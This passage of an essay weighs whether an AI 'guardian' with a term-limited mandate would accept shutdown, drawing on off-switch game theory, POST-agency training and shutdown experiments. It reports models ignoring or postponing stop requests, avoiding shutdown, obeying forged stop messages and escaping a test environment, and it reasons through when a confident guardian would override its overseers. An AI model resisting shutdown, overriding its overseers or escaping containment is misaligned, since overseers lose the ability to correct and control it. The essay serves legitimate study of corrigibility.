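Two later papers suggest that the pattern does not depend on these numbers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any kind of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

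This is the growth Hamilton described, where a protector sincerely judges that the danger continues. A guardian's confidence *p* rises as it gathers evidence. As it becomes more capable than its overseers, it will find more of their decisions mistaken, so its estimate of their error rate *e* rises too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. A guardian might come to see the council as similarly unfit to have an off switch.

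The guardian's task makes this worse because the harm it exists to prevent is enormous. If a good order is worth 100 instead of 10 and the overseer errs 20 percent of the time, the guardian should act alone once it is more than 44 percent confident that the order is good. It would then override people on some orders it thought more likely wrong than right.

An end date also removes the information that makes deferring worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human's choice is unrelated to whether the act is good, waiting for that choice is never better than the best of the other two options, acting at once or switching itself off. A guardian learns almost nothing about whether it should stop when its mandate ends because the date came and nobody acted, and only a little more when seven states out of thirty refuse to renew it. Automatic expiry makes a sunset clause useful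 against human protectors, but it gives an uncertain AI guardian little reason to obey. Dismissal by a simple majority that explains its decision would give the guardian a much better reason.

The model also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what people want. Its inventors admit that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do. A guardian with access to surveillance would have many other sources. Soares and colleagues had also pointed out that an agent may be certain of its goal and unsure only how to achieve it. For example, an agent that must maximize people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure which drug does this best, would study people's reactions and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

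Making the guardian as unsure as possible would have a drawback, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes a robot easier to correct but less useful.

### A guardian with no stake in the date

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a way to remove an AI's stake in its own survival. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the agent's life from start to shutdown. Such a guardian would prefer a good two-year term to a bad one, but would have no preference between any two-year term and any four-year term, however good either was. Because improving one of the terms would not create a preference between them, the designers do not need the exact match that Soares and colleagues found hard to maintain.

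Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent behaves as if it could not affect when it shuts down. It may still work on projects whose benefits come later, but it will not give up anything to stay running. He calls this a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents want what people want and also fail to make them averse to resisting shutdown.

The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and hides its earlier choices from it, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, study the method in simple game-playing agents and in language models. The game-playing agents collected coins on small grids and scored close to the maximum for both indifference to length and skill at each length. This task is much simpler than a guardian's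 work.

Thornley concedes that such agents can be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Honest work leaves a 99 percent chance that the agent will keep running and earn another $100, while theft leaves a 1 percent chance. Honest work is therefore worth about $100 on average and theft about $3. But the agent steals, because theft earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that any method short of perfect alignment will sometimes produce choices people dislike, and that people can at least shut this agent down.

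A guardian like this would not campaign for renewal, but the prospect of losing a vote would not restrain it either. Lauenroth counts that restraint among the main benefits of a sunset clause. The end date would still remove a bad guardian but would not encourage good behavior before the vote, so the council would depend more on its power to dismiss the guardian.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method reduces performance. If pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, an ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while a POST agent presses it only some of the time. This loss can grow without limit in games where a longer life is much more valuable. The objection is much weaker for a guardian, because the gain the agent gives up comes from extending its own term, which the mandate forbids.

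A more serious gap is that Thornley deals only with shutdown, while corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it also covers the systems an agent creates. A guardian could be indifferent to being shut down and still build a successor to carry on its work, so the sample mandate would still need its ban on copying and its inspectors.

### How current models behave

Biyani and colleagues inserted genuine stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave each model a way to check the request's signature. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a second set, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. No model complied every time, and the highest failure rate was 11.7 percent, for the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set.

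Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work. When told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, the same model decided to hurry. A guardian that treated its end date as a deadline might likewise issue a rush of orders in its last week, so drafters should bar new orders near the end of a term.

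Without the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23 percent of stop requests on the second set of tasks, up from none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4 percent, but it obeyed 26 of the 32 fake requests the researchers had hidden in its files, while Fable 5 obeyed one. A guardian that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, and the signed licence would address this by preventing saboteurs from switching it off with a forged message.

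Evidence about staying within authorized scope is less reassuring. The agents in the July break-in escaped from a test environment meant to contain them. Perez notes that OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, so the escape is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. Still, the systems closest in ability to a guardian are among those that developers have had trouble containing.

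### The pessimists and their critics

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the field is close to building superintelligence with "no robust means to steer and control" it. They expect humans to lose control by default, which would probably lead to human extinction. They want governments to build an international capacity to halt AI development. Soares and colleagues, three of whom worked at the same institute, wrote that failing to make an ambitious system corrigible seems sufficient reason to abandon the project.

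Thornley lists four reasons why training may fail. Developers may reward the wrong behavior, or the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards. Developers cannot check which lesson it learned, and it may start working against them during training. These reasons apply especially to a guardian, because it would already hold power the first time its mandate really expired.

Thorstad replies that such arguments need much stronger assumptions to show that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. One theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, in effect assumes that an agent's training gives no information about how it will behave in new situations. Thorstad compares this to expecting that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes might steal an albino one. Modern systems generalize, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds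 that knowing how most possible goals would make an agent behave tells us little about an agent with particular goals.

In the best-known experiment on whether AI models resist shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2 percent. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These results suggest that much of the resistance came from confusion about conflicting instructions, which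 careful drafting can reduce.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano the argument that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown may make corrigibility stable. The paper accepts this as the strongest reply to its pessimism, but answers that the training may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The yearly week without the guardian would help by making shutdown familiar and giving the council a record of how the guardian behaved.

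Thorstad's most useful distinction for a drafter is between what an agent wants and what it wants once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found on the pavement, but drops it when he tells it to. A guardian could likewise think that its mandate should continue and still prefer to honor the council's decision. It would not need to see the decision as evidence that its own view was wrong, which matters because an expiry provides so little evidence.

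Thorstad, however, is criticizing arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe, and someone who proposes to give an AI authority over others has to meet a higher standard. The lack of proof that shutdown is difficult does not show that this guardian will accept it. Most experiments so far stop a model partway through a programming task or a math problem. Before appointing a guardian, the states would need to test repeatedly whether it stops even when it has good reason to believe that stopping would let a disaster happen.
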